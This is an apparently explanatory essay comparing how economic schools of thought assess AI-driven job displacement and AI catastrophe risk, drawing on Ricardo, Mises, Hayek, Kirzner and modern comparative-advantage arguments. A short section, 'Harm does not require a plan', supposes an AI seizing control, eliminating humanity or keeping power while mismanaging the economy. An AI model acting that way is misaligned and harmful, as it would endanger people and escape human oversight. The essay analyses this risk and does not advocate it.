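# How Economic Schools of Thought Shape Judgments of AI Catastrophe and Labor Displacement

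## Four traditions and two questions about AI

Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to people when machines take over their work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived that argument and raised a newer one about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Both arguments depend partly on facts about the technology and partly on habits of reasoning that economists developed long before AI became a concern, such as how they think about firms' hiring decisions or about how much markets can reveal that no official could discover.

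Most of those habits come from neoclassical economics, growth economics, Austrian economics and libertarianism. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### How each tradition reasons

Neoclassical economics is what most universities teach simply as economics. Roy Weintraub, writing for the online economics library Econlib, lists its assumptions: people have rational preferences, individuals maximize utility (roughly, satisfaction) while firms maximize profit, and everyone acts independently on full and relevant information. Prices then adjust until buyers want as much as sellers offer, a state called equilibrium. A firm keeps hiring until one more worker would cost as much as that worker's extra output is worth. That extra output is the marginal product of labor, and in these models wages follow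 it, not average output per worker. So a neoclassical economist who thinks about AI wants to know what a machine costs and how it changes the value of one more hour of human work.

Growth economics is a branch of neoclassical work that studies whole economies over decades. Its models explain output by labor, capital (machines, buildings, software) and total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Growth economists attribute the long rise in productivity largely to ideas, because a discovery, unlike a tractor, can be used by every firm at once. They are therefore interested in AI that might produce ideas. The historical record makes some of them cautious. The Stanford economist John Cochrane observed at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that US growth has stayed around 2 percent a year, sometimes reaching 3 or 3.5, and that even the biggest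 technological changes never brought 10 or 15 percent.

The Austrian school began in Vienna with Carl Menger's *Principles of Economics* of 1871. Its German opponents coined the name as an insult, and its leading figures have worked mostly in Britain and the United States since the 1930s. Peter Boettke's entry for Econlib sets out the school's method in ten propositions, starting with the claim that only individuals choose. Value is subjective, and so is cost, because the cost of an action is the forgone alternative that the chooser would have valued most. Boettke borrows a thought experiment about a Martian at Grand Central Station who could learn to predict the crowds from the position of the clock hands and still not know that people were going to work. Austrians rank understanding people's purposes above predicting their behavior.

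Austrian economists also see competition as an activity, in which entrepreneurs notice opportunities that everyone else has missed and earn profit for doing so. This differs from neoclassical optimizing, which means picking the best of the options one already knows about. Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the claim that no central planner can gather the scattered knowledge an economy needs, has the same origin as this view of competition.

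Libertarianism is the political position that the state should do very little, and economists arrive at it in different ways. Milton Friedman reached it using methods that Austrians rejected. Friedrich von Wieser, an early Austrian and a teacher of Hayek, favored a fairly extensive welfare state.

George Mason University in Virginia has been a home of Austrian economics since the early 1980s, but some of its best-known professors fit school labels badly. Bryan Caplan is a committed libertarian who wrote an essay titled "Why I Am Not an Austrian Economist". Robin Hanson, also sympathetic to free markets, came to economics from physics and AI research and analyzes machine minds with ordinary supply, demand and growth models. Tyler Cowen leans libertarian, knows the Austrian literature well and co-wrote a mainstream textbook with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. In February 2026 Cowen discussed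 AI on the EconTalk podcast, and the Hoover Institution (2026) summed up his view of the future workplace as "not worried". That summer he and Tabarrok both signed the economists' statement "We Must Act Now". The free-market writer Mani Basharzad, in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), was unsurprised to find free-market economists on the list but surprised that they would call for immediate intervention on so little evidence. A school label would not have predicted either of Cowen's positions, though the two are compatible because the signatories expect large gains in living standards along with displacement.

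### Displacement and catastrophe

Labor displacement, the transfer of work from people to machines, is a different subject from existential risk, and evidence about one is mostly useless for judging the other. Neither a century of stable employment nor a wave of layoffs would show whether a machine will escape human control. *AI's real job threat is to Washington, not workers*, from the libertarian think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists as further reading an essay jokingly titled "Artificial Intelligence Will Merely Kill Us, Not Take Our Job", which is also a coherent forecast.

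The two questions also differ in the consequences of a mistake. Basharzad argues in the FEE piece that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. That rule is at least workable for jobs, because a government that waits too long can still help the people who lost out, but after extinction there would be nobody left to help. Some writers avoid the second question by changing its subject. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* treats the dangers of AI as fundamentally political, which would make the engineers who warn about them the wrong people to ask.

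Displacement can end in several ways, and the British cotton industry went through at least two. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. This displaced spinners on an enormous scale but caused little lasting unemployment. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that many former spinners changed trades.

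In 1806 about 184,000 handloom weavers earned 240 old pence a week. By 1820 there were about 240,000 of them, earning 99 pence, and their real wages had more than halved. An economist who counted only jobs would have seen a growing occupation. Power looms cannot explain the whole fall in wages, because Britain had only 2,400 of them as late as 1813, and the average wage across the cotton industry had already fallen from 200 to 150 pence by 1815. People could learn handloom weaving quickly and start with little money, so crowding in the trade probably caused part of the fall.

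A third possible result is a fall in the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while wages rise. Acemoglu and Johnson think automation usually pushes it down even when workers gain, because owners of capital gain more.

### What happens when one input gets cheap

How far the labor share falls depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent.

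Suppose a firm buys 100 hours of machine work and 100 hours of human work, each at £1 an hour, so half its spending goes to people. The price of machine work then falls to 25 pence an hour, while the human wage stays at £1. How the firm responds depends on the elasticity of substitution between machine and human work.

| Elasticity | Machine hours per 100 human hours | Spending on machines | Spending on people | People's share |
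|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | £50 | £100 | 67% |
| 1 | 400 | £100 | £100 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,600 | £400 | £100 | 20% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm cannot do much with extra machine hours unless it also has people, so it buys only twice as many, and the cheaper machine hours take up a smaller share of its budget. Economists call inputs with an elasticity below one gross complements. With an elasticity of 2, the firm buys far more machine hours, and people's share of the budget falls to a fifth.

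A smaller share for workers does not necessarily mean a lower wage. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the product gets cheaper, and workers in this example are better off when their share collapses than when it rises. An hour's pay buys 2.5 times as much of the product as before at an elasticity of 2, where their share collapses, compared with about 1.8 times as much at an elasticity of 0.5.

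That comfort depends on the conditions in the example, where machines get cheaper at tasks they already did and the firm still needs people for the rest. Automation in the stricter sense, where a machine takes over a task people used to do, widens the gap between the average product of labor and the marginal product that sets wages. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that theory does not guarantee the two will rise together.

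### The dispute over machinery

Say's law is the oldest general argument that machines cannot ruin workers, and it is often read as claiming more than it does. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist, argued in 1803 that production is the source of purchasing power, because someone who sells cloth can then buy bread. The law denies that a whole economy can produce more of everything than people are able to buy, which economists of the time called a general glut. The slogan "supply creates its own demand" came later. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, cites the historian Mark Blaug's view that Keynes invented it. Keynes also read the law as equivalent to full employment, which is a much stronger claim than that people pay for goods with other goods.

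In 1821 the Scottish economist John Ramsay McCulloch turned the law into a theory of jobs, which Marx later called the compensation theory. McCulloch imagined an invention that cut the price of cotton goods by nine-tenths, so that a tenth of the workers could make the old quantity. He argued that the other nine-tenths would still find work, because cheaper cotton would sell in far greater quantities or, if it did not, buyers would spend the money they saved on other things, whose makers would need more workers. The 1830 edition of his *Principles* says in a chapter summary that machines sometimes force workers to change occupations but do not tend to reduce the demand for labor.

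David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, had believed much the same, and as late as 1819 he assured Parliament that employers with machines still needed as many workers as before. Two years later, he withdrew that opinion in "On Machinery", a new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His reasoning rests on an example.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year on wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before and has no reason to regret building the machine if it keeps the profit at £2,000 a year. But after the capitalist takes the usual £2,000 profit,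 only £5,500 is left for wages, down from £13,000, and the workers whom the difference used to support have no work.

Nassau Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) retells the story with workers in place of pounds, which makes it easier to follow. Of twenty-six men, twenty produce the wages for all of them and six make things for the capitalist. Ten of the twenty then spend a year building a machine that, with seven men to run and repair it, produces wages for thirteen. Those wages cover the seven at the machine and the six who serve the capitalist, so the other thirteen lose their jobs.

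Ricardo argued that net produce (profit and rent) can hold steady or rise while gross produce, the total out of which workers draw their wages, falls. This is consistent with Say's law. Every good is still sold, but the economy makes fewer goods for workers because fewer workers have wages to spend. McCulloch missed this at first. Ishii recounts that McCulloch accused Ricardo of joining Thomas Malthus and other believers in a general glut, then apologized and raised a stronger objection. He argued that under competition a capitalist installs a machine to produce more cheaply, and total output cannot fall without prices going up, so Ricardo's case seemed to him to describe monopolists.

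Most later neoclassical economists sided with McCulloch, arguing that a competitive market would not waste resources by producing less than it could, though Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in the 1980s. Even if McCulloch was right about total output, workers could still lose. Ricardo himself had pointed out in 1820 that if machines drove wages down, employers would find it worth hiring people again, but at lower pay. His 1821 chapter also contains a second case, more worrying for AI than the first, in which demand for labor falls even if output does not. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food supporting fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses, so he makes the switch. The farm may then produce more than before while employing fewer men.

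Ricardo considered the extreme case in a letter to McCulloch of June 30, 1821 (in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*). He wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labour", and only capitalists would be entitled to consume anything.

It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. The Stone Center (2026), a research center at MIT, says he did so after seeing the weavers' living standards collapse. Acemoglu and Johnson more cautiously call this influence likely, since nobody has found the moment when it happened. Ricardo did not turn against machines, although the FEE essay counts the chapter as an early case of technological pessimism. In the chapter's last pages, he explains that inventions usually arrive gradually, that higher profits lead to new saving and eventually to new hiring, and that a country that discouraged machinery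 would only drive its capital abroad.

### What the lump of labor fallacy proves

Economists today usually answer fears of AI by saying that they rest on the lump of labor fallacy, and seldom cite McCulloch. The Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, quotes Robert Atkinson, who defines the fallacy as the idea that there is only a limited amount of work to be done, so that a job, once eliminated, is gone for good. This idea is mistaken because it ignores what people do with the money that higher productivity saves.

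It is a mistake to assume that when a machine takes a job, there is one job fewer forever, and the historical evidence against that assumption is strong. In Mises Wire's *The Robot Won't Take Your Job. The Government Might*, Attila Rebak points out that farming fell from 40 percent of the American workforce in 1900 to under 2 percent without leaving 38 percent of the country unemployed.

But a person can expect AI to hurt workers without assuming a fixed amount of work, as Ricardo did with machines. In his examples, workers lose because the owner moves money from wages into a machine, or because the food is better used to feed horses. Pointing out the fallacy also doesn't settle whether the new work will pay as well as the old, or how soon it will appear. Workers may wait decades for compensation, as in Britain, where economy-wide real wages were largely flat from the end of the 1700s until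 at least the 1820s. Rebak, in *Writing About AI, Economics and Fear*, accepts that adjustment can be painful and thinks the outcome will depend on whether institutions let people adapt.

The argument is hardest to defend if machines can do the new work too. More spending would still create more work, but employers would give it to machines. The Mises Wire essay takes this objection seriously, and Rebak does not rely on Say's law alone to answer it. He adds that clients pay for someone who stands to lose a license, a reputation or a fortune if the advice is bad, and that an AI has nothing to lose. The history of farming cannot settle whether customers will keep paying for that accountability, or how much human work they will pay for.

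## Human creativity and dispersed knowledge: the Austrian argument

Rebak's claim that clients pay for someone with something to lose is part of a broader Austrian argument about what people contribute to an economy. Austrians see an economy as a way of finding things out, such as which projects are worth their cost or what customers will want in five years. They think much of this knowledge is held by people with direct experience of local conditions, and some of it does not exist until somebody acts on a hunch. Most conclude that no computer could run an economy and that AI will not make workers superfluous. The claim about workers needs extra premises, which are weaker than the rest of the argument.

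### Mises on prices

The argument starts with Ludwig von Mises, who asked how a socialist state would decide what to build. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) concedes that the planners may know exactly what consumers want. He also concedes that citizens may trade their rations, even using money, so that one cigar comes to exchange for five cigarettes. But the state owns every mine, factory and locomotive, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no prices.

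Mises uses the example of a new railroad. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use up labor, iron, coal and machines. Comparing the savings with the costs requires adding tons of iron to hours of work, and only prices give them a common unit. Without prices, the state can still order the railroad, but it has to guess whether the savings justify the costs. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, summarize the argument in three steps: without private ownership of the means of production, there is no market in them; without a market, there are no prices that reflect scarcity; and without those prices, nobody can tell which technically possible projects are worth doing.

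Counting hours of labor doesn't solve the problem. Mises compares two products, P and Q, which each take ten hours of work. P uses two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce, plus eight hours of other labor. Q uses one unit of the material and nine hours of other labor. A planner who counts hours will treat them as equal, although P uses twice as much of a material that may be running out.

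Mises conceded that in a static economy, where the same events recur forever, planners could take over the last market arrangement and keep it going. But he thought no real economy was static, because conditions always change.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Friedrich Hayek also thought economic problems came from change, but he thought the difficulty was that no one person has all the relevant knowledge. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one mind knew everybody's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of pure logic. In reality the relevant facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of a machine that stands idle. A statistics office cannot pass on such facts because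 it has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Prices let people use knowledge they do not have. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Makers of substitutes for tin then adjust, as do makers of substitutes for those substitutes.

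Hayek limited his argument to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He allowed that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge.

Some Austrians distinguish Mises's argument against socialism from Hayek's. In *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"*, a postscript to Mises's essay, Salerno insists that the lack of economic calculation makes socialism literally impossible, and that the problem is more than a lack of decentralized knowledge. This distinction would matter a great deal if AI could give central planners every local fact. That would remove Hayek's obstacle, but on Mises's view planners would still have no way to price a locomotive. Hayek, however, thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the facts could reach the same solution as the market. If he was right, Mises's objection depends on Hayek's more than Salerno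 allows.

### Alertness, imagination and ingenuity

Neither argument explains who changes prices when they are wrong. Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, gave that role to entrepreneurs in his 1973 book *Competition and Entrepreneurship*. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner 1999) looks back on the book and describes the simplest case, in which the same good sells at two prices because some traders have not noticed. An entrepreneur who notices buys at the low price and sells at the high one, which closes the gap. Kirzner calls this noticing alertness. It differs from research, in which people know what they are ignorant of and decide how much to spend on finding out, because it removes ignorance that nobody was aware of.

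The entrepreneur in Kirzner's 1973 account invents nothing. Kirzner contrasted this figure with Joseph Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who upsets a settled economy with new products. Critics complained that Kirzner had left out uncertainty. He replied in a 1981 paper that once production takes time, the gap is between what inputs cost today and what the product will sell for later. He argued that seeing this gap takes boldness and creativity, because entrepreneurs partly make the future they are betting on.

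Ludwig Lachmann, another Austrian, put even more weight on imagination. In a 1976 passage reproduced in *Ludwig Lachmann* (2018), he calls the future "unknowable, though not unimaginable". Each person catches a different glimpse of it, and the more these glimpses differ, the more likely it is that one will prove right. *Bylund*, in Power & Market, explains that "unknown" would mean only that we lack information about the future, while "unknowable" means that there is no information to have. More data would not help a planner know such a future. Other Austrians think Lachmann went too far, and the Mises Review calls his claim a "philosophical dogma".

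Taken literally, Lachmann's premise that the future is unknowable applies to people and machines alike. It gives a good reason to have many independent forecasters rather than one, but no reason for all of them to be human.

Julian Simon, an American economist outside the Austrian school, made a related claim about natural resources. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that shortages raise prices, that high prices lead people to look for new supplies and substitutes, and that the search usually leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never occurred. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted price of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Simon won, though he would have lost the same bet in many other decades. In 1981 he could assume that the ingenuity behind these discoveries would be human, because machines supplied so little of it,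 but his argument only requires that ingenuity be plentiful.

### What Austrians conclude about jobs

The Austrian forecast about jobs also rests on the premise that human wants are unlimited while the means of satisfying them, including labor, are scarce. Mises Wire's *The Economics of AI* argues that scarcity would persist even if AI automated 99 percent of current tasks. On this view, there would always be some unmet want for an idle person to serve. If people stay out of work for years, something must be holding wages above the level at which employers would hire them. Mises blamed unions and governments.

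Power & Market's *AI and Quasi-Marxist Fears* gives two examples of governments changing the balance between workers and machines. Minimum wages have helped ordering kiosks replace counter staff in fast food restaurants. In Jamaica in the early 1990s, import fees made machinery so expensive that it was cheaper to build a small house by hiring twenty men at four dollars a day plus lunch. The piece also rejects the fear that automated factories will produce huge quantities of goods that unemployed people cannot buy, because firms invest for profit and would stop investing before that happened. This is a fair answer to the idea of a permanent glut, but firms could also sell to the owners of the machines, as Ricardo described to McCulloch.

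The weak premise is that labor is scarce. Limited means and unlimited wants guarantee that something will be scarce, but it could be energy or land. If machines can do the same work as people and cost little to copy, the economy may have too much human labor. Everyone could still find a job if wages were flexible, but the argument doesn't establish how low those wages might go.

The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* is more confident. It points out that people now pay "plant nannies" to polish their houseplants and send photos of them, a job that nobody in 1840 could have predicted. It also argues that if AI beat people at every task, even for customers who prefer a human touch, everything would be free and unemployment would not matter. This contradicts the Mises Wire essay, which holds that scarcity never ends. If the essay is right and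 land and energy stay scarce, goods will still have prices, and people who cannot earn a wage will need some other income to buy them.

### Cheap credit and the AI boom

Austrians worry more about how AI is financed than about AI itself. In their theory of the business cycle, the interest rate is a price from which firms infer how much people are willing to save. When a central bank lowers the rate by expanding credit, long projects look profitable even though the savings to complete them do not exist. Austrians call investment in such projects malinvestment.

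The effect of interest rates is largest for projects that pay off late. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and will return $150 million after ten years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, that return is worth about $123 million today, so the project is worth building. At 6 percent, it is worth about $84 million, which is less than the data center costs. A project that costs $100 million and returns $108 million after one year is worth doing at either rate.

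Smith, in *The Real Threat Is Artificial Credit, Not Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies this to AI, which requires enormous upfront investment and faces uncertain demand. AI took close to half of global startup funding in 2025, up from 34 percent in 2024, and he reports that data center capacity should double by 2030. Smith expects the technology to survive a crash, as railroads and the internet did. He thinks monetary distortion threatens workers more than automation does, because they lose their jobs when the boom ends and then blame the market.

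The timing doesn't fit well, because by Smith's own account the Federal Reserve's balance sheet peaked in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, and the boom took off while the central bank was raising interest rates. Smith can answer that the balance sheet is still 59 percent above its pre-pandemic level. Bryan Caplan also raised an older objection in his essay on why he is not an Austrian. He asked why business people, who can read about central banks in the newspaper, would plan as if artificially low rates would last.

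Lachmann's ideas allow for a bust without cheap credit. Mises Wire's *Ludwig Lachmann and the Role of Uncertainty in Economic Affairs* treats AI spending as a bet on an imagined future by investors whose guesses conflict. Some of them must be wrong, and companies will later have to find new uses for what they built. This account is easier to believe than Smith's but harder to test, since some investors are wrong in every boom. On either account, a wave of layoffs could follow an investment crash and be only weak evidence about whether AI can do the work.

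### Could an AI plan an economy?

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted Mises's point that planners need prices, but proposed to set them without a market. A Central Planning Board would announce prices for machines and materials, raising them where there was a shortage and lowering them where there was a surplus. Managers would keep their costs down at those prices. Hayek asked what would motivate the managers to do this and who would check their figures.

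Lange later argued, in an essay published posthumously in 1967, that a computer could solve the equations in under a second. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But Yuri Maltsev, who worked as an economist in Moscow, recalls in a foreword to Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices, and that a colleague joked it would take 30,000 years to produce a fully checked plan for the next year.

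Better computers have revived the idea of a planned economy. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that big data would make one possible within three decades. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) call such proposals "technosocialism" and see them as Lange's model with faster machines. In their view, assuming complete knowledge and fixed conditions means assuming that the problem is already solved. Those assumptions also rule out invention and growth.

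Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who teaches machine learning, reached a similar conclusion from a more technical direction. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, describes three barriers, in what he considers rising order of seriousness:

- A complex neural network needs around ten million labeled examples, he estimates, but reliable quarterly figures for the US economy gave only 292 data points between 1947 and 2019.
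- People change their behavior when policy changes, so old data mislead. Economists call this the Lucas critique. When American Airlines tightened its rules for free upgrades, Fernández-Villaverde became less willing to pay for business class, and no record of his earlier purchases could have shown by how much.
- People have reasons to hide what they know. His department of about 32 professors can assign next year's courses with a couple of hours in Excel, but a professor who would not much mind teaching a big new course has no reason to admit it without extra pay. If the department asked professors to name a price for each course, they would exaggerate.

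The point about data has weakened the most, because language models can handle many new tasks with few or no labeled examples. The point about incentives remains strong, since it does not depend on how capable the computer is. But the teaching example also counts against markets. Fernández-Villaverde admits that his department is too small for a proper market in courses and that everyone ends up unhappy.

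Other economists think computation does change the answer. Duncan Foley, whose work Boettke and colleagues discuss, found it ironic that Alan Turing was laying the foundations for computers that could handle such problems when Mises declared them insoluble, although Turing was still a child in 1920. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that computing power may still matter even if markets work as Austrians describe. Evgeny Morozov, in New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, takes discovery more seriously than Lange did and looks to digital feedback systems as another way of achieving it. User feedback can reveal that a product is bad, but it is less clear how a planner could use it to decide who may risk a factory on a product that nobody has used yet.

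*The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) goes further than Boettke and Candela, arguing that planners face a non-computable problem, one that no algorithm could solve however long it ran. But if the problem is that hard, markets probably do not solve it exactly either, and a planner would only have to match their results.

The most important practical challenge to Hayek may come from private companies. When Acemoglu (2023) asked whether generative AI undermines Hayek's argument, about thirty people sent Acemoglu Boettke and Candela's paper on Twitter, according to the interviewer in Mercatus Center's *Pete Boettke on Austrian Economics and the Knowledge Problem*. Two years later, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, built a model in which AI favors centralization, leading to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.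 They find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains that AI favors centralization by making local, unspoken knowledge transferable, so headquarters can use it without leaving the decision to the person who had it.

This would not have troubled Mises much. A giant firm still buys its steel and electricity at market prices, and he noted in 1920 that nationalized enterprises could function because they operated within a market. It is a bigger problem for Hayek, who thought decisions had to stay with the "man on the spot". People may resist. Fernández-Villaverde describes how a professor could mislead colleagues about his tastes from the day they hired him, and workers who know that an AI is learning their jobs have a stronger motive to mislead.

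### Harm does not require a plan

If the Austrians are right that no single AI could run an economy well, some catastrophe scenarios become less likely. An AI that got rid of humanity would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without the people who know their quirks, and if it understood this, it might prefer to keep those people alive. But it could also hand local decisions to many other AIs, and Robin Hanson expects a future in which AIs compete.

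Doing great harm takes much less knowledge than running an economy. Someone who releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid does not need to know the relative value of tin and copper. Economic calculation is hard because planners have to weigh countless ends against each other, whereas an attacker with one goal can waste resources and still reach it. The Soviet Union, the Austrians' favorite example of failed planning, built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and its government stayed in power for seven decades. An AI that took control and managed the economy badly would leave people poor, but it might still keep control.

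Markets also correct mistakes after the fact, when losses force a firm to change or close, but this only works if someone survives to learn from the mistake. Mises made clear that a builder who uses prices to calculate whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it spoils, and he ridiculed attempts to put a money value on the people lost in wars. His case for prices does not imply that they would reflect the risk of extinction.

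Mises Wire's *Does AI lead to Socialism?* quotes warnings from Turing, Stephen Hawking and others, and replies that people once feared writing and calculators too, and that nothing in AI requires the use of force. That may be true, but the warnings were about what AI could do, and neither writing nor calculators could act on their own. An Austrian who accepts Lachmann's view that the future is unknowable should be especially slow to offer such reassurance, because that future might contain a catastrophe as easily as a new industry.

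### Mathematics and the choice of problems

AI's mathematical results in 2026 would refute the Austrian argument if it depended on only people having new ideas. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function used to study prime numbers. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,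 found with AI, followed in November.

This is no problem for Hayek's argument, since mathematics is the kind of general knowledge he was willing to leave to experts. Simon's phrase "the ultimate resource" also still applies if we drop the assumption that the resource is human.

Austrians reply that solving a posed problem is different from judging what is worth doing. Mathematicians had chosen these problems long before, agreed on what would count as a solution and attached a million dollars to each. They had also looked for promising routes, and Quanta Magazine describes how two of them used computer models in 2013 to look for a situation in which a related set of fluid equations might fail. An entrepreneur gets no such help, and one who picks the wrong goal finds out only when customers stay away. According to Econlib, the idea that people do not take their goals, or the means of reaching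 them, as given comes from Mises and Kirzner.

This difference is real, but the evidence is mixed. Claude's August result was on a problem that the staff member had not set, although mathematicians had cared about it for decades. A long proof also requires many choices about which smaller problems are worth solving. Mises described the entrepreneur's skill as anticipating future demand better than other people do. Giving an AI a budget and tracking its profits or losses could test how well it does this.

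Even if the reply is correct, it applies to fewer workers than Austrians suggest. Most employees do not decide what is worth producing. They solve problems that a manager or customer gives them, and AI has become very good at that. Entrepreneurs might stay in business because of their judgment about what is worth producing, even as their staff lose their jobs.

### An AI agent as entrepreneur

A hypothetical AI agent runs a small wholesale business. It has learned which supplier delivers late and which customer is about to run short, and it buys and sells from its own budget. In Kirzner's 1973 account, the agent does an entrepreneur's work whenever it spots and closes a price gap that others have missed. Trading software already closes such gaps in financial markets.

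Several Austrians would object. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that planning removes entrepreneurs and that AI cannot recreate them. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* distinguishes data from knowledge and holds that AI cannot act on data without context from human minds. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* adds that language models compress patterns from data that markets produced, and so cannot supply the forward-looking knowledge that entrepreneurs create. This last argument is strong against a planner who abolishes the market and then consults a model trained on old prices, because old prices would be a safe guide only in Mises's static economy. It is much weaker against the wholesaler's agent, which receives new prices every day and learns from its own losses, as a human trader does.

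Ownership is a better test of who the entrepreneur is. *Alertness, Action, and the Antecedents of Entrepreneurship* criticizes Kirzner for treating entrepreneurship as discovery and ties it to owning and using assets. Mises argued similarly in 1920 that companies succeed because their managers have their own money at stake. By this standard, the agent is closer to an employee, and the entrepreneur is whoever owns the budget and loses it if the agent guesses wrong. But this distinction depends more on property law than on what the agent can do, and a legislature could change the law.

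Hayek argued that decisions should be left to whoever has the local knowledge, and his argument doesn't require the decision-maker to be a person. An economy of millions of competing AI agents could fully meet his condition while employing very few people. Humans would still matter in Austrian theory as consumers, because production exists to serve their wants. But people's wants affect prices only when they can pay, and most people pay out of their wages.

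## Comparative advantage and the level of wages

Many economists expect people to keep earning wages even if AI becomes better than them at every kind of work. Their argument belongs to price theory, the part of neoclassical economics that explains who does what by comparing costs. It rests on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than others, which means giving up less to do it. Ricardo set out the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries, in the book to which he later added the chapter "On Machinery".

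Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains comparative advantage with two gardeners. Working full time on one crop, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4, so both gain if she grows bananas, he grows carrots and they trade. Then Adam finds a technology that makes him ten times as productive. He can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, more of either crop than Betty, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, so he still gains by trading carrots for hers.

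Adam will give Betty at most 4 carrots for a banana, because he gives up 4 carrots to grow one himself. She can therefore earn up to 20 carrots for her 5 bananas, twice what she could grow alone. If Adam's productivity in both crops rises tenfold, he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, so Betty still earns no more than 20. She is no poorer, but all the growth goes to Adam, and her share of their combined output, measured in carrots, falls from 20 percent to about 2.4 percent.

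For AI, Hendrickson turns the idea into a rule. Let w be the hourly wage and c the price of a unit of compute, meaning computing power. L(j) is how much of task j a worker does in an hour, and A(j) is how much of it a unit of compute does. People do the task when

w/L(j) < c/A(j)

or, in words, when finished work costs less from a person than from a machine. If AI improves at every task, the right-hand side shrinks everywhere, which seems to leave nothing for people. Hendrickson answers that prices will move. Firms will want more compute and less labor, so c will rise relative to w until people are again the cheaper choice for something. Running more AI agents doesn't get around this, because every agent needs compute and bids up its price. He also expects a richer economy to invent new tasks.

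But in this account, people keep their work because their wages fall. Multiplying both sides of the rule by L(j) gives w < c × L(j)/A(j), so people stay employed only if they earn less per hour than it would cost to have a machine do what they do in that hour. Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence.

### Scarce compute

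In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives a reason the ceiling could stay high. In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces only $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient.

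The argument depends on compute being limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, since AI needs compute and people do not. He compares it to the limited time of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway. When readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap, he replied that the argument would hold however abundant it became, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, which would raise the opportunity cost of using it for anything else.

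That reply works if the supply of compute cannot keep up with demand. If companies can keep building data centers at the same cost per unit of compute, more demand leads to more data centers rather than higher compute prices.

### A bookkeeper and a machine

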